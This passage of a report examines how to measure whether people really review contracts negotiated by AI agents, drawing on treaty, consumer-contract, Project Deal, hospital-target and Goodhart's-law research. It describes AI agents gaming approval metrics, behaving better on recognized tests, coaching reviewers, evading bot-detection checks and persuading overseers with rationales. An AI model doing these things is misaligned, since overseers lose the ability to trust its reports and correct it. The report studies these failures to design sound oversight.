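| Not expected | 20 terms, such as free replacement of damp sacks | 4 terms, such as automatic renewal |

Only the four terms that were both unexpected and unacceptable count, so the surprise rate is 4 percent.

The owner knew about the payment in advance and hated it, but had a week's flour left and no other supplier. The surprise rate does not measure this kind of pressure, so it can be zero even for a contract that someone signs because they have no alternative.

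The free replacement of damp sacks doesn't count either, because it didn't harm the owner. But it is evidence of the same inattention as the renewal clause. If the mill had charged for replacing damp sacks, the owner would probably have approved the contract anyway.

The surprise rate, s, is therefore the product of two quantities. If u is the share of terms that the principal did not expect, and w is the share of those that are unacceptable, then

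s = u × w

For the bakery, u is 24 percent and w is about 17 percent. Suppose another owner expected only 10 percent of the terms, but had such a good agent that only 2 percent of the others were unacceptable. The surprise rate would be 1.8 percent, lower than the bakery's, even though this owner knows far less about the contract. Like the rejection rate, the surprise rate mixes the quality of the review with the quality of the agent, so an auditor should report u and w separately. An agent could also lower the rate by telling its users to expect the worst.

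A surprising event is different from a surprising term. If the price of wheat doubles and the mill passes on the increase under a clause the owner knew about, the owner is surprised only by the market.

### Governments that discovered their treaties when an investor sued

Bilateral investment treaties let a foreign investor take a government to international arbitration without first going through its courts. Some awards have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and if the government refuses to pay, the investor can seize its commercial property in most of the world. Developing countries signed these treaties in large numbers during the 1990s, when investors had brought few claims. Skovgaard Poulsen and Aisbett (2013), in *When the Claim Hits*, investigated whether those governments knew what they were agreeing to.

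Pakistan signed the first bilateral investment treaty, with Germany, in 1959, and many others from the early 1990s. In 2001 a Swiss company brought the first claim against it. Pakistan's attorney general, a leading expert on international law, had to look up the treaties on Google. The ministries had almost no records of the negotiations with Switzerland, and the government had to ask Switzerland for a copy of the treaty. The government now admits in its files that it occasionally signed such treaties to provide photo opportunities during official visits. A major Pakistani newspaper had run a series warning about the treaties in 1996. After the claim, officials blocked many negotiations, including one with the United States.

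To find out whether Pakistan was unusual, one of the researchers conducted 30 interviews with officials from 13 other developing countries that had each faced at least one claim. In 12 of the 13, officials whose agencies had to comply with the treaties had not realized before the first claim that the obligations were far-reaching and enforceable. In eight countries, even the negotiators had not realized this.

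In the other four of those 12 countries, negotiators seem to have understood a risk that finance ministries and regulators did not. The surprise rate therefore depends on whom the auditor asks. A company's purchasing manager, for example, may expect a delivery clause that surprises the people running the warehouse.

Officials who have just cost their country a lot of money have a reason to say they never knew the risk, so Skovgaard Poulsen and Aisbett also examined what governments did. Using data on 138 developing and transition countries from 1990 to 2009, they estimated that a first claim against a country cut the number of treaties it signed by about 35 percent and the number it ratified by about 17 percent. The estimates account for worldwide trends, the country's economy and foreign investment, and how many treaties it already had. When they dated the claim one or two years too early,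 the estimated drop in signings was only about half as large and no longer statistically significant, which suggests that the claim itself caused most of the change.

A government could react this way without having been careless. A claim against Pakistan is better evidence of Pakistan's risk than a claim against Argentina, so even a well-informed government should respond more strongly to claims against itself. The researchers reply that further claims against the same country had almost no additional effect, whereas a government updating its estimate step by step should have learned something from each. This is suggestive, but a government may learn most of what there is to learn from the first claim.

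Their stronger test was whether governments were more cautious about partners whose investors had a history of suing, as they should be if they were weighing the evidence. In data on pairs of countries from 1990 to 2000, a claim against a developing country reduced its rate of concluding new treaties by about 24 percent, but claims by the prospective partner's investors had no detectable effect. Governments apparently ignored information that was easy to get and directly relevant to the treaty they were considering.

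The officials may have exaggerated their ignorance. Skovgaard Poulsen and Aisbett think this unlikely, because people in different agencies and countries independently gave the same account, including some who would have had good reason to oppose risky treaties. Pakistan's missing files are harder to attribute to exaggeration, and a government that can't find its own copy of a treaty is unlikely to have studied it closely.

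Surprised governments have since ended, renegotiated and replaced treaties, as Huikuri describes in *Constraints and Incentives*. But they may not fix the term that harmed them. *Last Year's Model?*, which codes the contents of many treaties, finds strong evidence of learning in the rules that protect investors but not in the provisions for settling disputes. An auditor who looked for past surprises by checking which terms a principal changed in its next agreement would miss some.

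A company that uses an AI agent could repeat Pakistan's experience much faster. If the agent accepts the same liability clause in 1,000 contracts a year, the company may have thousands of them in force before anyone invokes the clause, and each year without a claim will make it look safer. One advantage for the company is that it can then tell the agent to refuse the clause in future contracts. The incentives also differ, because some governments treated the treaties as diplomatic gestures with little at stake, while a company usually signs a supply contract because it needs the supplies.

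### Asking customers what they expect before anything goes wrong

An auditor can find out that people are wrong about a term before it leads to a lawsuit. In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Ayres and Schwartz (2014) propose that companies survey their customers to find the terms that are worse than they expect, and warn them about those terms.

Ayres and Schwartz note that people learn about contracts in other ways than by reading them. Car buyers know that the warranty will run out, because they have owned cars before or have talked to people who have. Ayres and Schwartz see no need to make anyone read such a term. Their concern is what they call term optimism, where customers expect a better term than they have. Sellers have little reason to correct this mistake, because it makes customers too ready to buy. They do have reason to reassure customers who wrongly fear a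 bad term, since those customers may not buy otherwise.

Under the proposal, large consumer businesses would periodically ask a representative sample of customers, ideally chosen at random, what they think their contracts say. If significantly more than half were too optimistic about a term, the company could enforce it only after displaying it in a standard warning box and getting separate consent to it. The box would list terms in order of their importance to customers, and the company would have to show that most people who read the box understood it. The company could enforce terms that were as good as customers expected, or better, even if they appeared only in the fine print.

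Ayres and Schwartz tested the idea on Facebook's terms of service. They paid 242 people in New Haven, most of them on Yale's campus, $5 each to answer 25 questions. One question described a user who "likes" a pizza chain's page and whose grandmother then sees an advertisement with the user's name and photo. Most respondents correctly said that Facebook's terms allowed this. Only four terms clearly called for a warning. For example, most people did not realize that Facebook could share their list of friends with games and other applications even if they had set it to "Only Me".

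Ayres and Schwartz present this as a demonstration because the sample was small and unrepresentative. The results also depend heavily on the survey's design. Half of the respondents could answer "I have no idea", and the rest had to guess. If the researchers had included the first group and treated "no idea" as a sign of a problem, 11 terms would have needed warnings instead of four or five. (The fifth was a clause on which state's law applies, which customers got wrong without being clearly too optimistic.) But not knowing a term is different from expecting a better one. From the difference between the two groups, Ayres and Schwartz infer that people who said they had no idea would have guessed correctly 41 percent of the time, which is better than chance.

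The wording of survey questions also affects the results. Customers may not mind learning that a website can use their photos, but be shocked that it can sell them for funeral home advertisements, even if the same clause permits both. A company could choose bland questions to avoid having to warn anyone. Ayres and Schwartz would counter this by letting rivals and consumer groups submit their own surveys, though a rival has just as much reason to choose alarming questions.

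It is also unclear how much the warnings would help. Joshua Mitts tested them in an online experiment, *How Effective is Mandatory Disclosure?* (abstract published on the blog of Public Citizen, a consumer group). Participants chose between very similar providers with identical contracts, but only one provider warned them about unexpected terms. Three warnings had almost no effect on their choices. With six, 20 to 30 percent fewer people chose the provider that gave the warnings. Understanding improved by 9 to 10 percent however many warnings there were, and Mitts suggests that people may tune out a long list. Those who avoided the provider with warnings gained nothing, because the one they chose instead had the same terms without the warnings. A rule that applied to every seller would reduce this problem.

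Disclosure can also backfire. *Unintended Consequences*, an experiment on rebates, concludes that mandatory disclosures would probably make buyers even more optimistic about claiming them. In *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2017) found that people were more likely to consider a harsh company policy enforceable and morally defensible when they read about it in a contract's fine print than on the company's website. She argues that disclosing a harsh term does not change what people buy but discourages them from challenging the term later. Her experiment did not include a warning box, which might at least get people to read the term. But clicking "I assent to these unexpected terms" could make them feel even less entitled to complain.

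The majority threshold would work poorly for ratification. If 45 percent of bakery owners wrongly believed that their contracts ended after three years, no warning would appear, and those owners would still be surprised later. A negotiating agent could instead ask each owner what they expect to happen after three years, compare the answer with page 27, and point out any difference before asking for approval. Surveys would still help the developer decide which questions to ask, since similar clauses recur in many contracts.

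### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the closest evidence of how people judge deals that AI agents made for them. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled in ordinary language on Slack. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for items ranging from a snowboard to 19 ping-pong balls, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

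Anthropic secretly ran the same market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. The real run was one of the all-Opus runs, so the Haiku deals were only simulated and nobody lost money because of a weaker agent.

| Measure | Result for people with the stronger model |
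|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more per person |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness of their deals (1 to 7, with 4 as fair to both sides) | 4.05, compared with 4.06 for the weaker model |
| Satisfaction with their deals (1 to 7) | 0.2 points higher, not statistically significant |

The average item sold for about $20, so the price differences were 12 or 13 percent. Some gaps were much larger. One participant's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

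Before learning which run was real, participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs and ranked the results. Twenty-eight of those who ranked them had Opus as their agent in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. If people had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about one time in three.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The data fit that conclusion but don't prove it. With only 28 people, the ranking could not reliably detect a moderate preference for the stronger model. Some of the 11 may also have noticed the worse prices but cared more about getting an item they liked. Because the fairness scale runs from "unfair to one party" to "unfair to the other", deals lopsided in opposite directions could average out to a 4, which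 would look fair.

The agents closed these deals without asking their users to ratify them, and Anthropic notes that it does not recommend using agents this way in the real world. The experiment therefore measured how people judge finished deals, and it provides no direct evidence of how carefully they would have reviewed them beforehand.

An approval step might have stopped one participant's agent from buying him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The short interview had not revealed that he owned it, and he had no chance to intervene. He would probably have recognized the board if the agent had shown it to him before buying. A request to approve the sale of the bike for $38 would have been less useful, because the owner would not have learned from it that a better agent could get $65.

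The absence of surprise is poor evidence of a good deal, because people can be surprised only by a difference from what they expected. Someone who expects about $40 for a broken bike will be content with $38. The snowboard's owner could compare his purchase with what was already in his closet, but the bike's owner would have had to compare the price with a deal that never happened. Participants in Project Deal could at least compare four outcomes, while the bakery's owner will see only one.

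The same experiment suggests that a developer could look for this hidden loss by rerunning a finished negotiation many times with different models and comparing the results. If 20 reruns of the flour negotiation produced a median discount of 7 percent, the 4 percent that the owner got would look weak. But a simulated mill may be more generous than the real one, so the auditor should also check what similar bakeries pay. This is easier for flour, which many businesses buy, than for secondhand goods with no obvious price. The experiment's participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, and a business owner with three years of costs at stake might examine the price more closely.

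### Finding surprises without waiting for complaints

The simplest way to estimate a surprise rate is to count complaints, but many surprises come late. The bakery's owner will learn about the price adjustments on page 22 within a few months. The deadline for stopping the renewal passes after two and a half years, and the owner may not find out until the contract has renewed. By then the developer will probably have replaced the agent several times, so the complaint will be about a system nobody uses anymore. At a larger company, the manager who approved the contract may have left.

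Other terms never come into play. If a clause has a probability a of taking effect in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance that it does so within T years is

1 − (1 − a)^T

Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts with 100 terms each, and four terms in every contract would surprise the manager who approved it. The true surprise rate is 4 percent, or 4,000 of the 100,000 terms. If each surprising term has a 2 percent chance of taking effect in a given year, about 235 will have taken effect after three years. If managers report half of them, the company will hear about 118 and calculate a surprise rate of 0.12 percent.

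People may well report fewer than half of the terms that surprise them. *Justifying Bad Deals* describes several findings that consumers do not complain. One possible reason is that they blame themselves. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, found that most people think agreeing to fine print means less than agreeing to negotiated terms, but would hold the signer to both. A bakery owner who believes a signature settles the matter has little reason to report a renewal clause that surprised them.

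An employee may instead have an incentive to feign surprise. A manager whose boss is angry about a renewal can say that the agent's summary hid the clause, even if the manager knew about it and thought the discount justified it. Such false claims would make the surprise rate too high. The auditor can check them against the summary and the log of which pages the manager opened.

Faulty memory causes errors even when people have no motive to misreport. People who know how something turned out tend to think they saw it coming, which is called hindsight bias. An owner who has just lived through a renewal may sincerely say, "I always assumed it would renew", and the auditor would record no surprise. Hindsight bias lowers the measured rate of surprise and blame-shifting raises it, but there is no reason to think they cancel out.

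Recording expectations at the time of approval reduces both problems. Before the owner signs, the software could ask them to list everything in the contract that might cost the bakery more than $5,000. This question is general enough not to point them to the renewal clause. If the clause later costs $8,000 and isn't on the list, the auditor has better evidence of a surprise than anyone's recollection. The evidence is still imperfect, because the owner may have known about the clause but forgotten to list it, or expected it to cost less than $5,000.

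To account for delay and for terms that never take effect, the auditor can sample terms at random, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For each term, the auditor describes a situation it governs and asks the principal what would happen. The auditor then shows the principal the term and asks whether they would have refused it or demanded a change. If the company's auditor checked one term from each of 500 contracts and found 20 surprises, the estimated surprise rate would be 4 percent, plus or minus 1.7 points. Sampling 500 terms from only five contracts would provide much less information, because a manager who skipped one clause has probably skipped others.

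These answers are partly hypothetical. A manager loses nothing by telling an auditor that a renewal clause is unacceptable, but might have kept the clause during the negotiation to save the discount. The auditor should therefore state what removing the term would probably have cost, such as a discount of 3 percent instead of 4, and ask again.

Early sampling can also prevent harm. If an auditor asks the bakery's owner about renewal a year into the contract, the owner still has 18 months to give notice.

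A purely random sample will rarely include the most dangerous terms. If ten of the company's 100,000 terms could each bankrupt it, a sample of 500 has only about a 5 percent chance of including any of them. The auditor should sample high-stakes clauses more heavily and give each one less weight when calculating the overall rate. Someone has to identify those clauses first, but a clause like the ones in Pakistan's treaties may look like a formality until somebody uses it.

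## How each indicator can be gamed, and which are hard to fake

Gaming an indicator means changing its value without changing the quality of review it is meant to measure. For example, a manager can add an hour to the logged review time by leaving a contract open during lunch. Most of the shoppers, patients and testers in the studies described so far had no stake in their results. Managers will have one if their company pays bonuses for a high catch rate or if a regulator asks to see the approval log.

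### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern in the data tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. The social scientist Donald Campbell was more concerned with dishonesty. He argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it monitors.

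Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which an indicator can come apart from the goal behind it. Regressional Goodhart arises because no indicator is exact, so anyone who selects high scores also selects good luck. Suppose a company's managers have true catch rates that average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the company tests each of them with ten planted terms. Chance then adds an error with a standard deviation of about 16 points. If both follow bell curves, a manager's expected true catch rate is

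average + (score − average) × 10² / (10² + 16²)

For a manager who scored 90 percent, this comes to about 61 percent. A company that gives this manager its most important contracts will probably be disappointed, even though nobody cheated.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at the extremes. For example, managers who take 40 minutes over a contract have probably read more of it than those who take ten, but if the recorded time is nine hours, the manager probably left the contract open after they stopped reading.

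Causal Goodhart occurs when the person using an indicator changes it without changing what normally causes it. Careful readers spend longer on a contract, so a company might keep the "approve" button inactive for the first ten minutes. Every review then lasts at least ten minutes, and the log no longer distinguishes careful readers from people who just waited for the button.

In adversarial Goodhart, somebody with different goals exploits the indicator. One version, the cobra effect, is named after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred the snakes to collect the reward. Similarly, managers paid for every bad clause they catch might ask friendly suppliers to include a few. Adversarial Goodhart doesn't require a reward, only knowledge of how someone else will choose. If the mill knows that the bakery's owner compares only prices,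 it can offer a low price and recover the money through delivery charges.

### Who gains from a misleading number

A manager who approves a company's contracts may want to look diligent without reading them. The temptation probably grows as negotiating agents improve. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that more reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. A manager who expects one bad contract in 1,000 has little to gain from looking for it. The bakery's owner has less reason to pretend, having nobody to impress and bearing the cost of any bad contract.

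The organization wants to pass an audit, and it has more control than the manager because it chooses what the software records, which contracts managers see and which figures to report. It could send simple renewals through the approval step, let the agent conclude difficult contracts under a standing rule, and still report only accurate figures.

A counterparty such as the mill wants the bakery to accept terms that favor the mill. The bakery's statistics are useful to it only for predicting what reviewers will look for. If it knows that they have to object to something, it can add a harmless term for them to object to.

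The negotiating agent can game approval rates without a motive in the human sense. If its developer trains it to increase the share of deals that users approve, training will favor wording that gets approvals, whether or not it is informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned stand-in for human judgment, illustrates this with answer length. If longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information, a model may learn to write long answers that are no better. The researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate the stand-in actively, but warned that later ones might. Models have become far more capable since 2022, so this limitation is now much less reassuring.

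People can also distort a number without meaning to. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term accidental steering for when several parties change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. For example, if a company tracks review time per word displayed and the agent's developer shortens its summaries to make them easier to read, the time per word may rise and make review seem more careful.

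### How English hospitals met their targets

In 2001 the British government began publishing star ratings for public health care organizations in England, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers whose organizations did badly faced public criticism and could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined how these managers responded.

Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by spring 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no comparable system of targets and sanctions, between 10 and 22 percent had waited that long.

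Some of the improvement existed only in the records. Ambulances had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit, which produced a spike at eight minutes. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96 percent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but in a survey of patients the figure was only 77 percent. A gap of 19 points is hard to explain by patients misremembering alone.

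Other hospitals changed their practices in ways the government had not intended. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Doctors reported that hospitals often brought in extra staff while the government was measuring performance. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the targets did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

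In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organizations gamed their figures. Nobody had audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was real. Hospital managers risked their jobs over these targets, so gaming may be rarer at a company where the approval log matters less. But leaving a contract open on a screen is much easier than keeping patients waiting in ambulances, and it does no visible harm.

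### Decoys, trivial amendments and idle screens

A decoy raises the rejection rate by giving the ratifier something to refuse. Suppose the mill demands payment six months in advance, expecting the bakery's owner to object. The owner refuses, the mill drops the demand, and the contract comes back with the renewal clause on page 27 unchanged. An auditor who checks whether refusals were justified will find nothing wrong with this one. At a company whose managers refuse 19 of 1,000 contracts, decoys in another 40 would raise the rejection rate from 1.9 to 5.9 percent without stopping any more bad contracts. Both sides may like this, since the manager looks strict and the supplier can present dropping the demand as a concession.

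An auditor can look for clauses that appear shortly before approval and vanish after one objection. Rerunning the negotiation in simulation without the approval step may also show whether the agent would have removed such a clause anyway. Both methods require a complete record of the original negotiation. The supplier's internal plans would settle the question, but the auditor is unlikely to see them.

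Amendments are even easier to produce because the manager needs no help. Changing "shall" to "must", or moving a delivery from 6:00 to 6:10, counts as an amendment in a simple log. Reviewers can filter out most of these by coding each change for its origin, materiality, direction and survival. At 15 minutes per contract, coding 240 amended contracts would take 60 hours. Managers who know the coding rules can still make changes that only look material, such as capping the company's liability above any plausible claim.

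Leaving a contract open without reading it takes no effort. A company can respond by recording scrolling and mouse movements, but this surveils its employees and penalizes anyone who prints the contract and reads it on paper. Scrolling and mouse movements also no longer guarantee that a person was there.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in online surveys while posing as a person. The agent simulated reading times suited to its persona's education, moved the mouse like a person, and typed its answers key by key, with errors and corrections. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions designed to expose inattentive respondents. It could also read a short scenario and answer comprehension questions about it. When Westwood asked it for US state capitals,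 it got 95.5 percent right while posing as someone with a postgraduate degree, and 30 percent while posing as someone who had not finished high school. A mediocre score therefore doesn't prove that a person took the test. The agent ran on o4-mini, a 2025 model, and newer models have long been more capable.

Critics replied that Westwood had shown only what was possible. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, pointed out that survey platforms also check each participant's identity and history. One co-author works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 percent of 400 responses from a 13th. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake and that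 outsiders could not examine its detection tool.

Identity checks would do little to expose such an agent in an approval log, because the manager using it would be a real employee with a real account and a long history. The time and money needed to avoid detection are more relevant. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to a range of AI agents. The five best tests wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of the people and caught every survey completed by six agents whose designers had tried to evade detection without knowing the tests. Another agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practice on them, was never caught, although it did not try to evade one of the five. However, it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run,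 when participants earned $1.

A $6.23 cost of cheating protects a survey that pays $1, but it would not protect approval logs, because a manager who earns $60 an hour would save $50 worth of time by not reading a 12,000-word contract. A company could keep changing its checks so that nobody can practice on them, but it would have to keep paying for new ones.

### Coached answers, familiar tests and vague warnings

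Someone who takes a comprehension test at their own desk can ask an AI system for the answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, though they may not all have used AI. Zhang and colleagues note that their tests may not detect people who answer a survey themselves with some help from a language model.

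The negotiating agent could also coach the owner on the questions it expects. A tester can prevent both by choosing questions at random and asking them in person. This takes the tester's time, and experienced managers may resent it. It can also exclude legitimate help, so an owner who relies on an independent lawyer should be allowed to bring one. Help distorts the score only if the owner didn't have it when approving the agreement.

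Planted terms lose their value once managers can recognize them, which can happen if a tester always uses the same style or the same few clauses. A manager could also compare the contract on the screen with the supplier's copy and object wherever the two differ, which would catch every planted term without the manager understanding any of them. Testers can guard against both by asking managers to explain their objections and by adapting new clauses from past contracts that caused losses. Since managers talk to one another, the company will regularly have to pay lawyers to write new clauses.

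The agent may learn to recognize tests too. If it warns about bad clauses more reliably in test contracts than in real ones, managers who rely on its summaries will do better in the tests than in real reviews. Ghanem's ratio, which compares how often reviewers miss planted faults with how often they miss the system's own faults, could reveal the difference.

A developer can lower the surprise rate with a vague warning, such as "further terms on price, liability and duration may affect your costs". An owner who reads this may hesitate to call the automatic renewal a surprise, even though the warning was too vague to predict it. Before approval, the auditor can ask the owner what will happen at the end of the third year, and treat the warning as worthless if the owner can't answer. This takes a few minutes per clause, so it is practical only for the most important clauses.

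### When the agent writes the request for approval

A negotiating agent usually writes the message that asks for approval, so it can influence the ratifier as well as the terms. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment on this kind of influence at MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. In it, 72 experts and 156 other screeners judged 48 real entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, or with recommendations and a written rationale.

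When the AI recommended rejecting an entry on subjective grounds, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it included a rationale. Rationales made no significant difference for objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts. Experts were affected as much as non-experts.

Rationales may increase agreement without helping people recognize good advice. A conference version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that evaluators did better with AI recommendations than without them, but that adding rationales brought no further improvement. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the latest version concludes that recommendations improved decisions only when given without rationales, because people overrode fewer of the AI's mistakes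 when they saw rationales.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the harm in this experiment came from rejecting good ideas, whereas a negotiating agent would usually argue for approval. But later studies of other tasks have found similar effects. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) found that such explanations made people rely more on AI predictions without significantly improving their accuracy. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan et al., 2026), a randomized trial with 111 medical students, misleading explanations made diagnoses worse, while correct ones did not significantly improve them.

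Expertise may offer some protection against persuasive explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the AI whether it was right or wrong, but the effect was much weaker among people with clinical training. The MIT Solve experts had no such advantage, perhaps because they were judging matters of opinion. An experienced purchasing manager might resist a bad argument about the price of flour but accept one about whether the mill is a "reliable long-term partner".

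HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people in the same study often found vague or generic rationales more convincing. If the same is true of contracts, training an agent to win approval could make its requests more persuasive and less informative. Questioning the agent may not solve the problem. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes research in which, when professionals tried to check an AI system's output, it pushed back and tried to persuade them.

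One remedy HospiMedica mentions is to have people commit to a view before they see the AI's. The bakery's owner could read a neutral list of terms and note any objections before reading the agent's rationale, although this adds time to every approval. A company can also measure the rationale's effect by randomly including or omitting it in test contracts. If managers approve more of the bad contracts when the rationale is included, it is making their review worse.

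### What it costs to fake each indicator

The table lists the indicators from easiest to hardest to fake. The order is a judgment, because nobody seems to have measured how hard each one is to fake in negotiated agreements.

| Indicator | Cheapest way to fake it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Leave the contract open | Nothing |
| Surprise rate from later surveys | Add a vague warning to every summary | One reusable sentence |
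| Simple amendment rate | Change a few words | Seconds per contract |
| Rejection rate | Refuse a decoy or an acceptable contract | A short delay |
| Comprehension score from an unsupervised test | Ask an AI system | A few dollars at most |
| Rate of material, lasting amendments | Arrange concessions with the supplier | A cooperative supplier |
| Surprise rate checked against earlier predictions | Coach the principal on likely questions | Explaining many of the terms |
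| Comprehension score from a supervised, random test | Memorize the terms | Most of the work of reading |
| Catch rate for secret, varied terms, with controls | Get the answers from the tester | A corrupt tester |

Some indicators appear twice because how an indicator is measured can matter more than which one is chosen. The catch rate would rank among the easiest to fake if managers knew which terms to expect. Indicators are hard to fake when the easiest way to get a good score is to do the review.

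A simple calculation shows when faking pays. Let R be the cost of an honest review, F the cost of faking it, q the chance of getting caught and L the penalty. A manager who cares only about money will fake the review if

F + q × L < R

With R at $50, F at $6.23 and a penalty of $500, faking pays unless the chance of getting caught is at least 9 percent. Many managers would read the contract anyway because they consider it their job. Bevan and Hood warn that such managers may not stay honest if they see colleagues get better ratings by gaming the indicators.

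### Secret tests and friendly testers

The best defense against most of these tactics is a test that is secret, random and independently run. People can prepare only for tests they know about, and in the survey experiment only the agent that knew about the tests escaped detection, while the other six were caught. Random timing would have made it harder for English hospitals to bring in extra staff for the measurement period. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know a camera's location but not whether it is on. They recommend explaining the process in advance and publishing the details afterwards.

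Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, observes that people may see secret or randomized measures as unfair, and that secret measures become less secret as people work out what earns a reward. Managers who can't tell what the company wants may also stop trying to provide it.

More seriously, testers may side with the people they test. Bevan and Hood recount that supervisors in Soviet industry had a stake in the same success indicators as the factories they supervised, so they tolerated or even encouraged gaming. An auditor whom a company pays and can replace has a similar reason to plant terms that are easy to catch, or to warn managers about them. Secrecy can make this worse, because outsiders cannot see how easy the test was.

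Suppose managers catch 30 percent of bad terms, but a friendly auditor tips them off about 80 percent of the planted ones. The reported catch rate will be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 86 percent. If a tester the company did not choose then plants 20 bad terms, the managers will catch about six. At a true rate of 86 percent they would catch about 17, so even a small independent test can expose collusion on this scale. A test this small would not detect hints that raised the catch rate only from 30 to 40 percent.

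The auditor could make collusion harder by depositing the planted terms with a third party before the test and publishing them afterwards, so that others can judge how hard they were to spot. Auditors should also visit and talk to staff. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors got a useful tip from an employee on almost every visit. A manager might tell an auditor that everyone knows which contracts are tests.

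These measures cost money, and the second tester could also be corrupt. But without them, secrecy protects dishonest auditors as well as honest ones. Using several AI systems does not guarantee independence either, because the same developer may have made the models that negotiate the contract, summarize it, plant the terms and grade the results.

### Using a robust measure as a target

An indicator that nobody can fake may still do harm as a target, because people neglect what it leaves out. The hospital that delayed follow-up appointments did see its new eye patients on time. If a company rewards managers for catching planted terms in supply contracts, they may spend less time on leases. They may also refuse more good contracts, unless the company counts false alarms.

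El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing an indicator too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how the gap between the indicator and the goal is distributed. Harm is more likely if the distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are too common to ignore. This may well be true of contracts, since a manager who catches 95 percent of planted terms could still miss one unusual liability clause that costs more than all the others combined.

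A company can reduce the pressure by setting a minimum catch rate, as airports do for screeners, instead of rewarding higher scores. But people may then aim for the minimum. Manheim gives the example of a legal limit on airline crews' working hours, which led airlines to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible. A manager who could catch 95 percent of planted terms may likewise relax if the minimum is 80 percent. If the company responds by basing next year's minimum on this year's results, managers have a reason to catch fewer terms than they could.

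Lower stakes would keep the indicator more informative. Bevan and Hood quote the view that most performance indicators are "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that they prompt an investigation but don't provide an answer. A company could respond to a low catch rate by finding out how the manager works, without cutting their pay. Managers might put in less effort than they would for a bonus, and the English waiting times suggest that strong incentives can bring some improvement.

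A company that wants to motivate managers to review contracts carefully, and also to measure how well they do it, can run two tests. One is a regular test with a minimum standard that every manager knows about. The other is a small secret test, run by someone else, that doesn't affect anyone's pay. If scores rise on the regular test but not on the secret one, managers are learning to pass the test without getting better at reviewing contracts.

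## What courts, regulators and auditors accept as proof of real review

European law has long restricted decisions that machines make alone. A French law of 1978 barred courts from judging a person's behavior solely by automated processing, and a European directive generalized the idea in 1995 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Regulators and judges have therefore had to work out whether a person really took part in a decision or only signed it.

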